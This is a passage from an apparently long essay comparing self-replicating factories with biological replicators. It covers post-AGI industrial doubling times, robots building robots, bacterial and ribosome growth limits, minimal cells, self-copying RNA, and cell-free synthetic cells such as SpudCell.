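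This weakens the estimate of 9 to 14 months, which accounts for the end of fossil fuels by doubling the equipment that mining needs. That adjustment adds only about a month, while Binder's own calculation for solar power with batteries adds about seven months. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that clean energy at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one. One to two years is therefore a fairer summary of the calculation with 2017 methods, assuming people consume none of the output.

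Binder's later work supports this. A sector's payback time is the time its equipment needs to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. It is about a month for machine tools and about 19 months for electricity from solar panels, the longest of any sector. Lighter panels that last one year instead of 25 could shorten this a great deal, but nobody makes them on a large scale.

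### Possible is not the same as likely

The von Neumann growth rate is the maximum speed at which industry could expand, assuming robots did all the work and the owners reinvested everything. It doesn't measure how likely either condition is. In a note on the Effective Altruism Forum introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, the writer objects that Binder has shown rapid growth to be possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

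Binder thinks economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and he accepts that they may be right about that. He disputes only the idea that growth would stay slow even with full automation.

He also argues that partial automation would allow a lot of growth. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years. But the argument assumes that people can easily change jobs. If the remaining task is polishing EUV mirrors, a truck driver would need several years of training before being much help.

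Governments could also forbid it. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to sustain, because any country that allowed automated industry would soon be far richer and better armed than its neighbours. That is plausible for a doubling time of a year or two, but it is a political judgement that data on industrial inputs can't support.

### Robots that build robots

Robots have helped to make robots for more than forty years. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* describes a plant in Japan that belonged to Fanuc, a maker of industrial robots and machine tool controllers. Robots loaded metal into automatic machine tools, which cut parts for more robots and kept running through the night with hardly anyone present. People assembled the parts during the day and looked after the machines. Other companies supplied the metal and the chips.

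Today's humanoid robots are meant for the jobs that Fanuc left to people. The Chinese company UBTECH began delivering its Walker S2 robot in quantity in late 2025, mainly to factories. In earlier trials in car plants, its humanoids carried boxes, sorted parts and checked for defects, while people did the more delicate fitting. XPENG, a Chinese carmaker, announced in November 2025 plans to begin mass production of a humanoid called Iron by the end of 2026. XPENG designs the robot's AI chips but has no chip plant, so another company has to make them.

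As replicators, these factories are not very far beyond Fanuc's. A humanoid that carries boxes in a robot factory replaces some labour, but the factory still buys its chips, magnets and metal, and people still build and repair the machine tools. The important change is that AI can now control some robots. As Binder points out, operators have used remote-controlled arms for skilled work since the late 1940s, when they began using them to handle radioactive material. The arms were good enough, but each one needed a person to guide it. Current AI systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, but that is still well short of fitting a bearing.

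Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought describe a stage before full automation in which people still do the physical work, but under AI direction. Workers might wear cameras and get advice on each task as they do it. Davidson and Hadshar guess that output could rise about tenfold, from more productive workers (twofold), better-run companies (threefold) and office workers moving to manual jobs (twofold). This estimate is very uncertain because it multiplies three rough guesses. The claim that this stage would come before full automation is more convincing, since phones and headsets are much easier to supply than capable robots.

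In 1986 Drexler forecast that assemblers, his proposed molecular machines, would arrive before industry could run entirely without people. Neither had arrived by the end of 2026, so the forecast could still come true, but it looks much less likely than it did. Full automation needs better control of existing kinds of machine, which AI is improving quickly, while nobody has built an assembler. Forethought puts nanotechnology last, after robot factories, but says AI might develop it sooner.

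## Bacteria as working nanoscale replicators

Bacteria are natural molecular replicators that have been copying themselves for more than three billion years. Biologists know most about *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long. It can copy itself in about 20 minutes in warm, nutritious broth.

### How a bacterium copies itself

An oily membrane encloses the cell. Protein pumps and channels in the membrane bring in small molecules and let out waste. The cell breaks down sugar and uses the energy to make ATP, a small molecule that powers most of its machinery. Microbes typically use about 10,000 joules for each gram of new cell material. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) tries to explain this figure from basic physics.

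The cell's plan is its DNA, a double chain of four kinds of unit called bases. Each kind pairs with only one other, so either strand is enough to reconstruct its partner. To copy the DNA, proteins pull the strands apart, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase builds a new partner for each strand, one base at a time. (An enzyme is a molecule, usually a protein, that speeds up a chemical reaction.)

Protein production begins when another enzyme, RNA polymerase, copies a gene from the DNA into RNA, a similar but less durable chain. A ribosome then reads the RNA three bases at a time and joins amino acids in the order set by the RNA's sequence. Proteins contain 20 kinds of amino acid, and molecules called transfer RNAs bring the right one for each triplet of bases.

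The new chain folds into a compact shape as some of its amino acids attract each other and others avoid water. Folded proteins then drift until they meet partners whose surfaces match their own, and stick to them. Ribosomes themselves form through this process, called self-assembly, from about 50 proteins and three strands of RNA.

Meanwhile, the membrane grows as new fatty molecules (lipids) and proteins join it. Finally, a protein called FtsZ forms a ring around the middle of the cell. The ring tightens and splits the cell in two, and each half gets a copy of the DNA and about half of everything else.

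Von Neumann described his self-copying constructor four years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, yet it corresponds closely to a bacterium.

| Von Neumann's scheme | In a bacterium |
|---|---|
| The chain that describes the machine | DNA |
| The copier, B | DNA polymerase and the proteins that help it |
| The constructor, A | RNA polymerase and ribosomes |
| The controller, C | Proteins that start DNA copying, trigger division and switch genes on and off |
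| The stock of loose parts | Sugar, amino acids and other small molecules |

Unlike von Neumann's constructor, which uses up its chain as it reads it, a cell can read its DNA any number of times because its ribosomes work from disposable RNA copies. A cell also copies and builds at the same time. More importantly, von Neumann's machine has to join every part in the right place, whereas a ribosome only makes protein chains. The proteins' shapes determine how they fit together, so the DNA needs no separate instructions for assembling them.

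DNA also doesn't describe the whole cell. A new cell gets its membrane and first ribosomes from its parent, and DNA can do nothing without them. In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes* (2026), researchers inactivated a bacterium's genome (its full set of DNA) but left the rest of its machinery working. When they put in a synthetic genome, the cell came back to life. The experiment shows that von Neumann's description and machinery can be separated in a cell. It falls well short of building a cell from scratch, because the dead bacterium supplied everything except the genome.

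### The ribosome's speed limit

Ribosomes make the proteins for new ribosomes, which limits how fast a cell can grow. In *E. coli*, those proteins contain 7,249 amino acids in total, according to *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate* (2018). In a rich medium, a ribosome adds 19.2 amino acids per second, so the time it needs to make a full set is

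7,249 ÷ 19.2 ≈ 378 seconds, or 6.3 minutes.

The parts then take about two minutes to assemble. This estimate is uncertain because researchers infer it from the growth rate, and a 10% change in the assumed speed of the ribosome changes it threefold.

A population of ribosomes can double in less than the 8.3 minutes that these figures add up to. As in NASA's calculation for lunar factories that pool their labour, new ribosomes start work before each old one has finished a full set. If all the ribosomes made only ribosomal proteins, their growth rate g, per minute, would satisfy

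g × 6.3 = e^(−2g).

The right-hand side is the number of ribosomes two minutes ago as a fraction of the number now, because ribosomes start working two minutes after their proteins are made. The solution is g ≈ 0.124, which gives a doubling time of about 5.6 minutes.

The fastest bacteria come close to this limit. *Vibrio natriegens*, from salt marshes, can double in 9.4 minutes and *Clostridium perfringens*, which infects the gut, in about six, as Nahas reports in *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*. If *C. perfringens* had the same ribosomes as *E. coli*, they would have almost no capacity left for making anything but more ribosomes. But it grows best at a higher temperature, so its ribosomes probably work faster.

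A whole cell takes longer to copy than a ribosome because the ribosomes also have to make all the other proteins. If a share f of their work goes into ribosomal proteins, and assembly time is ignored, then

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × 6.3 minutes ÷ f.

For *E. coli* to double in 20 minutes, its ribosomes must spend a fraction f of about 22% of their work making ribosomal proteins. The other 78% goes into pumps, enzymes and other proteins, many of which keep the ribosomes supplied. Similarly, in an economy of steel and machines, assigning more machines to build machines speeds up growth only until steel runs short. *Transcription-translation machinery* (2021) describes several interdependent loops in the cell. For example, ribosomes make the parts of RNA polymerase, which makes the RNA that ribosomes need.

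An *E. coli* cell contains about a billion linked amino acids. Nahas calculates that a single ribosome would need more than two years to join them, but the cell has between 10,000 and 100,000 ribosomes working in parallel. At 15 amino acids per second each, about 56,000 ribosomes could join them all in 20 minutes.

*E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes even though copying its DNA takes about 38 minutes. The DNA has about 4.6 million base pairs, and two sets of copying enzymes start from the same point and work in opposite directions at about 1,000 bases per second each. The cell starts new rounds of copying before earlier ones are complete, so a newborn cell inherits DNA that is already partly copied for its own offspring. Protein folding can also cause delays, since some proteins take as long to fold as the cell takes to divide.

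Mehta and Kondev tried to derive a minimum doubling time from the physics of chemical bonds. Molecules must cross an energy barrier to react, and the height of this barrier largely determines how long a reaction takes. They imagined a cell in which every protein copies itself. With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, the cell would double in eight minutes, which is close to the shortest doubling time on record. But with 0.4 electronvolts it would take about ten seconds, and with 1 electronvolt about 3,000 years. The calculation shows that the measured speeds are reasonable, but it is far too sensitive to the barrier height to predict them.

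### England's heat bound

In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), the physicist Jeremy England calculated the least heat that a bacterium must give off to copy itself. By the second law of thermodynamics, the less likely a process is to run in reverse, the more entropy (disorder) it must produce, and a cell produces most of its entropy by releasing heat. England therefore needed to know the probability that one of two bacteria would turn back into the food it came from within a single division time.

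Nobody can calculate that directly, so he used an event that he argued must be more likely: all the peptide bonds in the cell, which link its amino acids, break by themselves. He also had to explain why the other bacterium had not divided by then. The least unlikely way, he argued, was that it did divide and one of its offspring fell apart too. With two cells disintegrating, the bound is

minimum heat = 2n × ln(n × bond lifetime ÷ division time) + entropy term,

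where n is the number of peptide bonds in a cell and the unit of heat is the typical thermal energy of a molecule, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. England took n as 1.6 billion, the bond lifetime as 600 years and the division time as 20 minutes. The first term is then about 75n. He allowed up to 10n for the entropy term, which covers the order that the cell creates as it builds itself. Real *E. coli* cells give off about 220n, less than three times the minimum. In the version he published the next year, the figure was about six times, according to Trafton (2013), in *Physicist finds that E. coli replicate close to thermodynamic limits of efficiency*.

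Either way, the bound barely limits how fast a cell can divide, because the division time appears inside a logarithm. Halving the division time adds only 1.4n to the minimum heat. If a cell could keep its heat output at 220n, the formula would allow it to divide in less time than an atom takes to vibrate. Trafton likewise reports that bacteria could grow much faster without breaking the second law.

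England applied the same idea to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in an hour. The reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and it releases about 10. A DNA version would have to release at least 16, because DNA lasts millions of years longer and so its formation is harder to reverse. By this reasoning, DNA could not copy itself by the same reaction at that speed.

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that such calculations rest on an impossible assumption. They suppose that each replicator copies itself at a fixed rate g and turns back into its original ingredients at a fixed rate d. For a population of N replicators, this would require

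entropy produced per copy ≥ ln(g ÷ d) + ln N.

The right-hand side grows without limit as the population grows, but the entropy from making one replicator stays finite, so the two fixed rates cannot both be real. Replicators usually decay into something other than their ingredients, as a dead bacterium becomes debris instead of sugar and oxygen. Kolchinsky concludes that in that case no universal law connects the decay rate with the heat of copying.

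This objection seems decisive against the RNA calculation, which uses the ordinary rate at which RNA falls apart. It is weaker against the *E. coli* estimate because England tried to put an upper limit on the chance of an exact reversal. But he assumed that the bonds break unaided, and cells contain many enzymes that break peptide bonds. The true minimum could therefore be lower than he thought.

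### The smallest working set of genes

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute wanted to know how few genes a cell needs to grow by itself. They started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which already has a small genome and lives as a parasite in goats and other ruminants. They synthesized its genome chemically and put it into a cell of a related species, which then lost its own genome. The resulting cell, syn1.0, had 901 genes and doubled in an hour.

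In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016) report that their first design left out 440 genes that seemed unnecessary. They divided the design into eight segments and tested each one together with the other seven-eighths of the original genome. Only one segment produced living cells, and those cells grew poorly.

Part of the trouble was that many genes help a cell grow without being strictly essential. To identify these genes, the team inserted pieces of DNA at random places in the genome, disabling a different gene in each cell, and let the cells compete for more than 40 generations. Cells that had lost a useful gene gradually disappeared.

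Backup genes were harder to find. *E. coli*, for example, has two genes for making the amino acid asparagine and can survive losing either one, but not both. In the team's second design, each of the eight segments worked with the rest of the original genome, but the eight together did not produce a living cell. Some segments were missing one gene of a pair, and others were missing its backup. Testing the parts of a self-replicating factory one at a time would miss the same kind of fault.

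After further rounds of design and testing, the team obtained syn3.0, which has 473 genes, fewer than any known natural cell that can grow by itself.

| Task | Genes in syn3.0 |
|---|---|
| Turning genes into RNA and protein | 195 |
| Copying and preserving DNA | 34 |
| Membrane and transport | 84 |
| Chemistry inside the cell | 81 |
| Not assigned | 79 |

In von Neumann's terms, the constructor needs nearly six times as many genes as the copier. This makes sense because the copier only has to match bases, while the constructor has to translate them into a different kind of molecule.

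Simplifying the cell raised its doubling time from 60 minutes to 92 for an intermediate version with 516 genes, and to about 180 for syn3.0. Some of the cells also grew into long filaments or large bubbles. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) describes a sturdier version, syn3A, with 19 genes restored, including the one for FtsZ. Syn3A has 493 genes, forms regular round cells and doubles in about two hours.

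The team that made syn3.0 could not assign a specific function to 149 of its genes. Researchers have since worked out what many of them do. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) used computational methods to predict functions for about a quarter of 56 proteins that were still unexplained. Several are probably pumps that move molecules through the membrane. The predictions still need laboratory tests. The syn3.0 team could write a working plan for a replicator without understanding all its parts, but only because those parts had already evolved.

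The low gene count of syn3.0 also depends on a rich growth medium. The cell makes its own large molecules, but the medium supplies almost all the small ones it needs, including amino acids, lipids, vitamins, and the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Because the medium contains plenty of glucose, the team could delete 34 of the 36 genes for using other carbon sources.

Syn3A has so few genes that the whole cell can be simulated. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated its chemistry, DNA copying, growth and division through a complete cell cycle in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*. Simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, one used only for the DNA, according to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. Over repeated runs, the average simulated cycle time was within two minutes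 of the real cell's.

That is impressive, but the researchers used measurements of real cells to build and refine the model, so some of the agreement is expected. The simulation also averages the behaviour of molecules instead of following every atom. *Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) describes a more detailed model with 7,193 proteins, but the modelled cell has half the diameter of a real one, and so about an eighth of the volume.

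### Living on light, air and minerals

Some bacteria need no rich medium. *Prochlorococcus*, abundant in the oceans, lives on sunlight, carbon dioxide, water and dissolved minerals. It makes all its own amino acids, lipids and vitamins, so it is a close natural counterpart to the robot Hofstadter wished for, which would start from ore. The most compact strains have about 1,700 genes, between three and four times as many as syn3.0, and usually double about once a day. Some of the extra genes help the cell cope with changes in its surroundings and are not needed for living without a rich medium.

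Much of the difference lies in chemistry. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* reports that syn3A has 143 genes for metabolism and transport and 212 for genetic information, a ratio of 0.67. Breuer and colleagues put the ratio at 2.23 in *E. coli*, which can live on sugar and salts. Similarly, chemical processing takes most of the power in NASA's lunar factory because the feedstock is raw soil.

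A more self-sufficient cell also needs more energy and time to grow. Mehta and Kondev estimate that a cell needs about ten times as much energy per gram when it has to make its own amino acids. Growth times are more fairly compared within one species than between two. *E. coli* typically doubles in 40 minutes to an hour on glucose and salts alone, compared with 20 minutes in rich broth.

Some organisms reproduce far more slowly, and their feedstock is only part of the reason. Microbes that get their energy from ammonia take between a day and several months to double, and bacteria in the rock beneath the deep sea may take years. Mehta and Kondev distinguish cells limited by the speed of their chemistry from those limited by their energy supply, and the deep-sea bacteria probably belong to the second group. The fastest photosynthetic bacteria double in about two hours when they have bright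 light and plenty of carbon dioxide, which is as fast as syn3A on its rich medium. Self-sufficiency requires more genes, but it doesn't have to make a replicator very slow.

### Why molecules make the job easier

A bacterium makes all its proteins from 20 amino acids, using one kind of machine. A new protein usually needs only a new gene, and sometimes other proteins to help it fold, whereas a new kind of part in a factory often needs new tooling. This keeps r, the number of extra parts needed to make each part in the closure calculation, close to zero.

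A mechanical designer can borrow this idea by building everything from a few standard blocks, but a block used in both a frame and a motor is unlikely to be ideal for either. Proteins largely avoid this compromise because 20 amino acids can form chains with very different shapes and properties.

Molecules of the same kind are also identical, so an amino acid is never slightly too long, whereas a lathe can pass on a small error to its copy. The ribosome may insert the wrong amino acid, but the rest of the chain is still exact. Designers can partly imitate this with blocks that snap into fixed positions, like LEGO bricks, which corrects small placement errors at each joint. But the blocks still have to be accurate, and the moulds used to make them wear out.

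Delivery by diffusion is much harder to borrow. Heat keeps molecules in constant random motion, which carries parts around the cell without conveyors or robots. The average time to drift a distance L is about

L² ÷ 6D,

where D measures how easily the molecule moves. For a typical protein in a bacterium, D is about 10 square micrometres per second, so crossing one micrometre takes about a sixtieth of a second. Crossing a metre at the same rate would take about 500 years.

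Heat also can't move large parts. The thermal energy of a molecule would lift a one-gram block by less than a billionth of a billionth of a metre. Somebody has to shake the blocks instead, as the Penroses did with their track. Larger parts need more energy to shake and are more likely to damage each other.

Chemical proofreading is easier to imitate. DNA polymerase picks the wrong base roughly once in 100,000 times, which would mean dozens of errors in every copy of the *E. coli* genome. The enzyme checks the fit of each base after adding it. If the base is wrong, the end of the new strand swings to another part of the enzyme, which cuts the base off. This lowers the error rate to about one in ten million bases, and repair enzymes that check the finished DNA lower it to roughly one in several billion. At that rate, only about one new cell in a thousand has a new error.

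The ribosome checks each amino acid's carrier twice before using it, a method biochemists call kinetic proofreading. If a wrong carrier passes each check 1% as often as a right one, it passes both only 0.01% as often. The cell spends energy between the two checks on a step that is very hard to reverse, so a rejected carrier leaves and has to start again. Accuracy also takes time. Nahas reports that Oxford biophysicists suspect DNA polymerase can't copy faster because it has to open and close around each base to check it.

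A machine shop can do the same by measuring every part before fitting it and then testing the assembled piece. The two checks have to be independent, though, because measuring a dirty part again with the same gauge won't help.

Bacteria can also tolerate many of the mistakes that remain. One bad ribosome among tens of thousands makes little difference, and enzymes break down many faulty proteins so that the cell can reuse their amino acids. An Autofac has no spare machines and can't easily turn a spoiled bearing back into good steel. A second milling machine would make the Autofac more reliable, but every copy would then have to include two.

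## Copying molecules and cells assembled from purified parts

Every bacterium gets its membrane and first ribosomes from another bacterium. A nanoscale replicator built from scratch has no parent, so people have to assemble the first one from non-living components. Some researchers look for a single molecule that can copy itself. Others enclose purified proteins, ribosomes and DNA in a membrane to make an artificial cell.

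### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

In the mid-1960s the American biologist Sol Spiegelman wanted to find the smallest molecule that could replicate. He started with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria and carries its genes on a single strand of RNA. The strand has 4,217 units, called nucleotides, according to *Viruses and Evolution*, though Freitas and Merkle give a round figure of 4,500. Spiegelman put the RNA in a test tube with loose nucleotides and replicase, the enzyme that copies it. He repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube of nucleotides and replicase, so strands that multiplied slowly were gradually lost.

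The virus needs genes for its coat and its replicase inside a bacterium but not in the tube, where a strand that had lost them by accident took less time to copy. In 1967, Mills et al. reported that the RNA had lost 83% of its length by the 74th transfer. A strand that short takes about a sixth of the time to copy, so it can double six times while a full-length strand doubles once, making 64 copies instead of 2.

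Losing 83% leaves about 700 nucleotides. Most later accounts give a final length of about 220, which probably belongs to a smaller variant from later experiments.

The final RNA had lost all its genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognizes, according to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. The enzyme could not have copied it without that sequence. The short RNA multiplied very quickly in the tube but could no longer live as a virus. Freitas and Merkle point out that it would have great difficulty recovering that ability, because losing a gene is far easier than evolving a new one.

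*Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* notes that this RNA does not replicate itself, because the replicase copies it. The biochemist Manfred Eigen later left out the RNA and found that, under the right conditions, replicase and loose nucleotides produced replicating strands by themselves. The most important part of the feedstock was therefore the replicase, a finished enzyme that only a living cell had been able to make.

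### Copying along a template

Some molecules can copy themselves without an enzyme. In the simplest case, a strand T pairs with two shorter pieces, A and B, which line up end to end along it and so join much faster than they would while drifting freely. If the designer chooses a sequence that is its own complement, the new strand is another T. The feedstock, A and B, already contains the whole sequence of T in two pieces.

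The pairing that brings the pieces together also causes the main difficulty. A finished copy pairs with the template along its whole length, so it holds on more tightly than either piece did, and a template with a copy stuck to it can't make another. Let N be the number of strands. If most of them are stuck together in pairs, the number of free strands is proportional to the square root of N, and only free strands make copies. The growth rate is then

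dN/dt = k√N,

where k depends on the chemistry and the supply of pieces. The solution grows with the square of time instead of doubling at regular intervals. For example, going from 100 strands to 400 takes as long as going from 400 to 900.

In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce, at the Scripps Research Institute, reported a pair of RNA molecules that largely avoid this problem. Both are ribozymes, RNA strands that fold up and act as enzymes. The first joins two pieces to make the second, and the second joins two other pieces to make the first. Each new ribozyme separates from the one that made it easily enough for the population to grow exponentially, doubling in about an hour.

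*Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems* describes how Lincoln and Joyce then mixed 12 such pairs with the 48 pieces needed to copy them and kept transferring samples to fresh supplies. Sometimes a ribozyme joined halves that belonged to different pairs. Discover's *Chemicals That Evolve in the Lab May Simulate Earth's Earliest Life* reports that after 77 doublings, all the original ribozymes had died out and three of the new combinations dominated.

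This is real evolution, but within narrow limits. Twelve left halves and twelve right halves can combine in 144 ways, so a ribozyme passes on about 7 bits of information (log₂ 144 ≈ 7.2). The pieces also arrive otherwise fully bonded, so each copy needs only one new chemical bond, much as the robot needs only a fuse.

Larger DNA structures can also serve as templates. In 2021 researchers reported a set of 16 designed DNA strands. Four of these strands link up in order along a row of four linked strands. Warming and cooling the mixture separates the rows and starts the next round. The process needs no enzyme, but the experimenters must supply all 16 strands.

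*Enzyme-Free Exponential Amplification via Growth and Scission of Crisscross Ribbons* (Ershova, Minev and colleagues, 2023) describes DNA ribbons that replicate by growing longer and splitting, instead of by copying along the side of a template. Each ribbon consists of many short strands that cross each other. A new strand attaches firmly only if it can bind several strands already in the ribbon, so loose strands readily extend a ribbon but rarely start one. The Penroses' wooden blocks also needed a seed, for much the same reason. When a ribbon splits, both fragments keep growing, so the number of ribbons increases exponentially. The copy forms at the end of the original, so the two don't have to peel apart, but something has to break the ribbon.

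### RNA that copies RNA

A molecule that joins ready-made halves can make only combinations of those halves. To copy any sequence, it has to build from much smaller pieces, as DNA polymerase does in a bacterium. Many biologists suspect that early life used RNA both to store information and to copy it, so they have looked for a ribozyme that can copy RNA in general, including itself.

*How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (2026) traces the progress of ribozymes that copy RNA. In 2001 the best one could add up to 14 bases to a strand. By 2013 one could make strands of more than 200 bases, longer than itself, but only from certain templates, and it could not copy its own sequence. Later ribozymes copied both strands of short RNAs, and one could keep replicating the hammerhead, a small ribozyme that cuts RNA, accurately enough for the copies to work.

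These copying ribozymes are typically 150 to 300 nucleotides long and tightly folded, and both the length and the folds make them harder to copy. The strands also stick together after copying. A double strand of 30 nucleotides separates only above about 90 °C, and at that temperature RNA soon breaks down if the solution contains the magnesium the ribozyme needs. When the solution cools, the separated strands rejoin within seconds or minutes, but the ribozyme takes hours or days to copy them.

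Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025), in *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*, found a way to keep the strands apart. They supplied the ribozyme with triplets, which are pieces three nucleotides long. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Acid and heat (80 °C) separate the strands in a dilute solution.
2. The researchers neutralize the acid, and triplets bind along the separated strands, which stops them from rejoining.
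3. The solution freezes at −7 °C. As ice forms, it squeezes the dissolved molecules into the remaining liquid and makes them more than 200 times as concentrated. The ribozyme then joins the triplets into new strands.

In one experiment the team supplied all 64 possible triplets and a mixture of random templates. Short RNAs emerged that increased by a factor of up to 1.37 per cycle, which is a doubling about every 2.2 cycles. Corrected for dilution during the experiment, the most successful group increased about 60,000-fold.

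The feedstock included the ribozyme, triplets, and short starter strands called primers. The ribozyme could copy only a fragment of itself, so the team had to keep adding more of it. They also had to change the acidity and temperature in every cycle.

### A ribozyme of 45 nucleotides

The same laboratory, in Cambridge, England, then looked for a shorter ribozyme. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, began with roughly ten trillion random RNAs and selected those that could join pieces along a template. After 18 rounds of selection, and some trimming, they had QT45, which has only 45 nucleotides. (QT stands for "quite tiny".)

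In a full cycle, QT45 has to copy another QT45 strand into its complement, then copy the complement back into QT45. The ribozyme can carry out both reactions, though so far only in separate tubes. Supplied with all 64 triplets, it completed 0.24% of the complementary strands in 72 days. The second reaction completed 0.17% in the same time, but the team had to supply the right triplets and one ready-made piece of six nucleotides.

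That piece was included because QT45 binds so tightly to its complement that adding more ribozyme stopped the copying before it was complete. The longer piece binds to the template more tightly than two separate triplets would, which keeps part of the template open.

The strand's two functions also conflict, because QT45 works as an enzyme only when folded and as a template only when unfolded. The tube contains both forms at any moment, and triplets shift the balance by holding strands open. With too few triplets, the templates stay folded, and with too many, the enzymes unfold.

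QT45 is still very far from sustaining itself. The second reaction contained ten ribozymes for every template, so it made about one new QT45 for every 5,900 present. In the team's standard conditions, half the ribozymes break down in about 117 days. If the same rate applied here, about 35% would break down in 72 days, which is roughly 2,000 lost for each one made. The result is still important because no earlier ribozyme of this kind had made either of its own two strands. QT45 has also been through only 18 rounds of evolution to improve it.

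### The error threshold

Suppose that a faster version of QT45 made copies more quickly than they broke down. It could still fail by making too many mistakes. If a ribozyme copies each nucleotide correctly with probability q, and the strand has L nucleotides, a cycle through the complement and back involves 2L copying steps. The chance that all of them are correct is q²ᴸ. If correct strands multiply s times as fast as faulty ones, they persist only when

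s × q²ᴸ > 1.

Biologists call this limit Eigen's error threshold. QT45 made its complement with 94.1% accuracy per nucleotide. If it were equally accurate in both directions, correct strands would have to multiply about 240 times as fast as faulty ones. At 97.4% accuracy, which a larger ribozyme has reached, they would need to multiply only 11 times as fast. For a ribozyme of 200 nucleotides with that accuracy, the requirement would rise to about 38,000 times as fast, which is why a short ribozyme is valuable.

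This formula treats all mutants alike, although some still work. Gianni and colleagues therefore measured how well nearly all the single and double mutants performed and used the results in a more detailed model. At QT45's present accuracy, fewer than 0.5% of the strands in a population would be active, compared with about 12% at 97.4% accuracy.

Bacteria stay far below the threshold because their copying enzymes check each base. Those enzymes are proteins, and making proteins takes ribosomes, transfer RNAs and dozens of other parts. A researcher can take all of this machinery from bacteria to get accurate copying, but then the replicator has to make the machinery as well.

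### A mixture that makes proteins

The usual starting point for building a cell from purified parts is PURE ("protein synthesis using recombinant elements"), a mixture that Japanese researchers introduced in 2001. It contains 36 purified proteins, plus ribosomes, transfer RNAs, amino acids, nucleotides and a chemical energy source. When someone adds a gene, the mixture makes RNA from it and then the protein. *A partially self-regenerating synthetic cell* (2020) compares a self-copying version of such a mixture to von Neumann's constructor.

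To copy itself from small molecules, PURE would have to make its 36 proteins, its transfer RNAs, its ribosomes and its DNA. Researchers have made much more progress on some of these than on others.

In *PURE makes PURE*, Mottaghi and Maerkl (2026) used PURE to make its own proteins. They added genes for all 36 to a single batch. They included 35 times the usual amount of DNA for EF-Tu, which carries loaded transfer RNAs to the ribosome and makes up about half the protein in PURE. The new proteins had a chemical tag that the original ones lacked, so the researchers could pull them out with magnetic beads. They then combined the new proteins with ribosomes and the other ingredients, and this second-generation mixture produced a fluorescent protein.

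The quantity was much too small, though. The first batch contained 350 micrograms of these proteins and made 28 micrograms of new ones, or 8%. A growing cell keeps its old proteins, so it has to make 100% of its existing stock before it divides. If it makes only a fraction p, its concentration of proteins is multiplied by

(1 + p) ÷ 2

in each generation. With p = 0.08, the concentration falls to 54% after one division and to about 5% after five, even if no protein breaks down.

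Another doubt is that ribosomes from bacteria often carry traces of other proteins, so the second-generation mixture might have worked even if a few of the 36 new proteins did not. Mottaghi and Maerkl acknowledge this, but several of the new proteins, including EF-Tu, are essential to their mixture.

PURE can keep renewing smaller sets of proteins for longer. Mottaghi and Maerkl cite an experiment in which it renewed the 20 enzymes that load amino acids onto transfer RNAs through up to 20 rounds of dilution. *Continuous in situ synthesis of a complete set of tRNAs* (2025) reports a system that makes a full set of transfer RNAs and uses them to sustain protein production.

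Ribosomes are much harder. The larger of a ribosome's two halves has 35 components, which assemble properly only if they are concentrated enough to meet. *Autonomous Biogenesis of Early and Late Assembly Intermediates* (2026) explains that PURE divides its limited capacity among dozens of proteins, so each reaches only a small fraction of a micromolar. Researchers who assemble ribosomes from purified parts use about a micromolar of each. In the paper's experiments, components made in PURE formed both early and late stages of the larger half, but not a finished ribosome.

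DNA copying works better, partly because the enzymes can come from a simple virus, phi29, which needs only four proteins to copy its DNA. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* (2026) combined phi29's method with four bacterial enzymes that make membrane lipids, all inside tiny membrane bubbles called liposomes. The genes for these lipid enzymes were on the same DNA that the system copied. The researchers supply the enzymes' starting materials, glycerol phosphate and a ready-made fatty acid compound. *A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro* (2026) describes a genome that produces a bacterium's more elaborate copying system.

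### SpudCell

In July 2026 Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their colleagues at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, an artificial cell that grows, copies its DNA and divides. The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) presents it as a complete set of cell behaviours reproduced in chemistry, which is accurate in a sense but leaves out how much the researchers have to supply.

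SpudCell is a liposome filled with a version of PURE and the DNA-copying enzyme from phi29. Its genome has about 90,000 base pairs, spread over seven rings of DNA called plasmids. The table draws mainly on an engineer's account, Calles, in *SpudCell, what is that?*

| | What SpudCell makes | What it gets from outside |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | Copies of all seven plasmids | Nucleotides |
| Proteins | Some of 31 of PURE's 36 proteins, the DNA-copying enzyme and a membrane protein | EF-Tu and four others, plus more of the 31 |
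| Ribosomes and transfer RNAs | None | All of them |
| Membrane | No lipids | All its lipids |
| Energy | None of its own fuel | Energy-rich molecules |
| Division | The membrane protein | Two more components, or a push through a filter |

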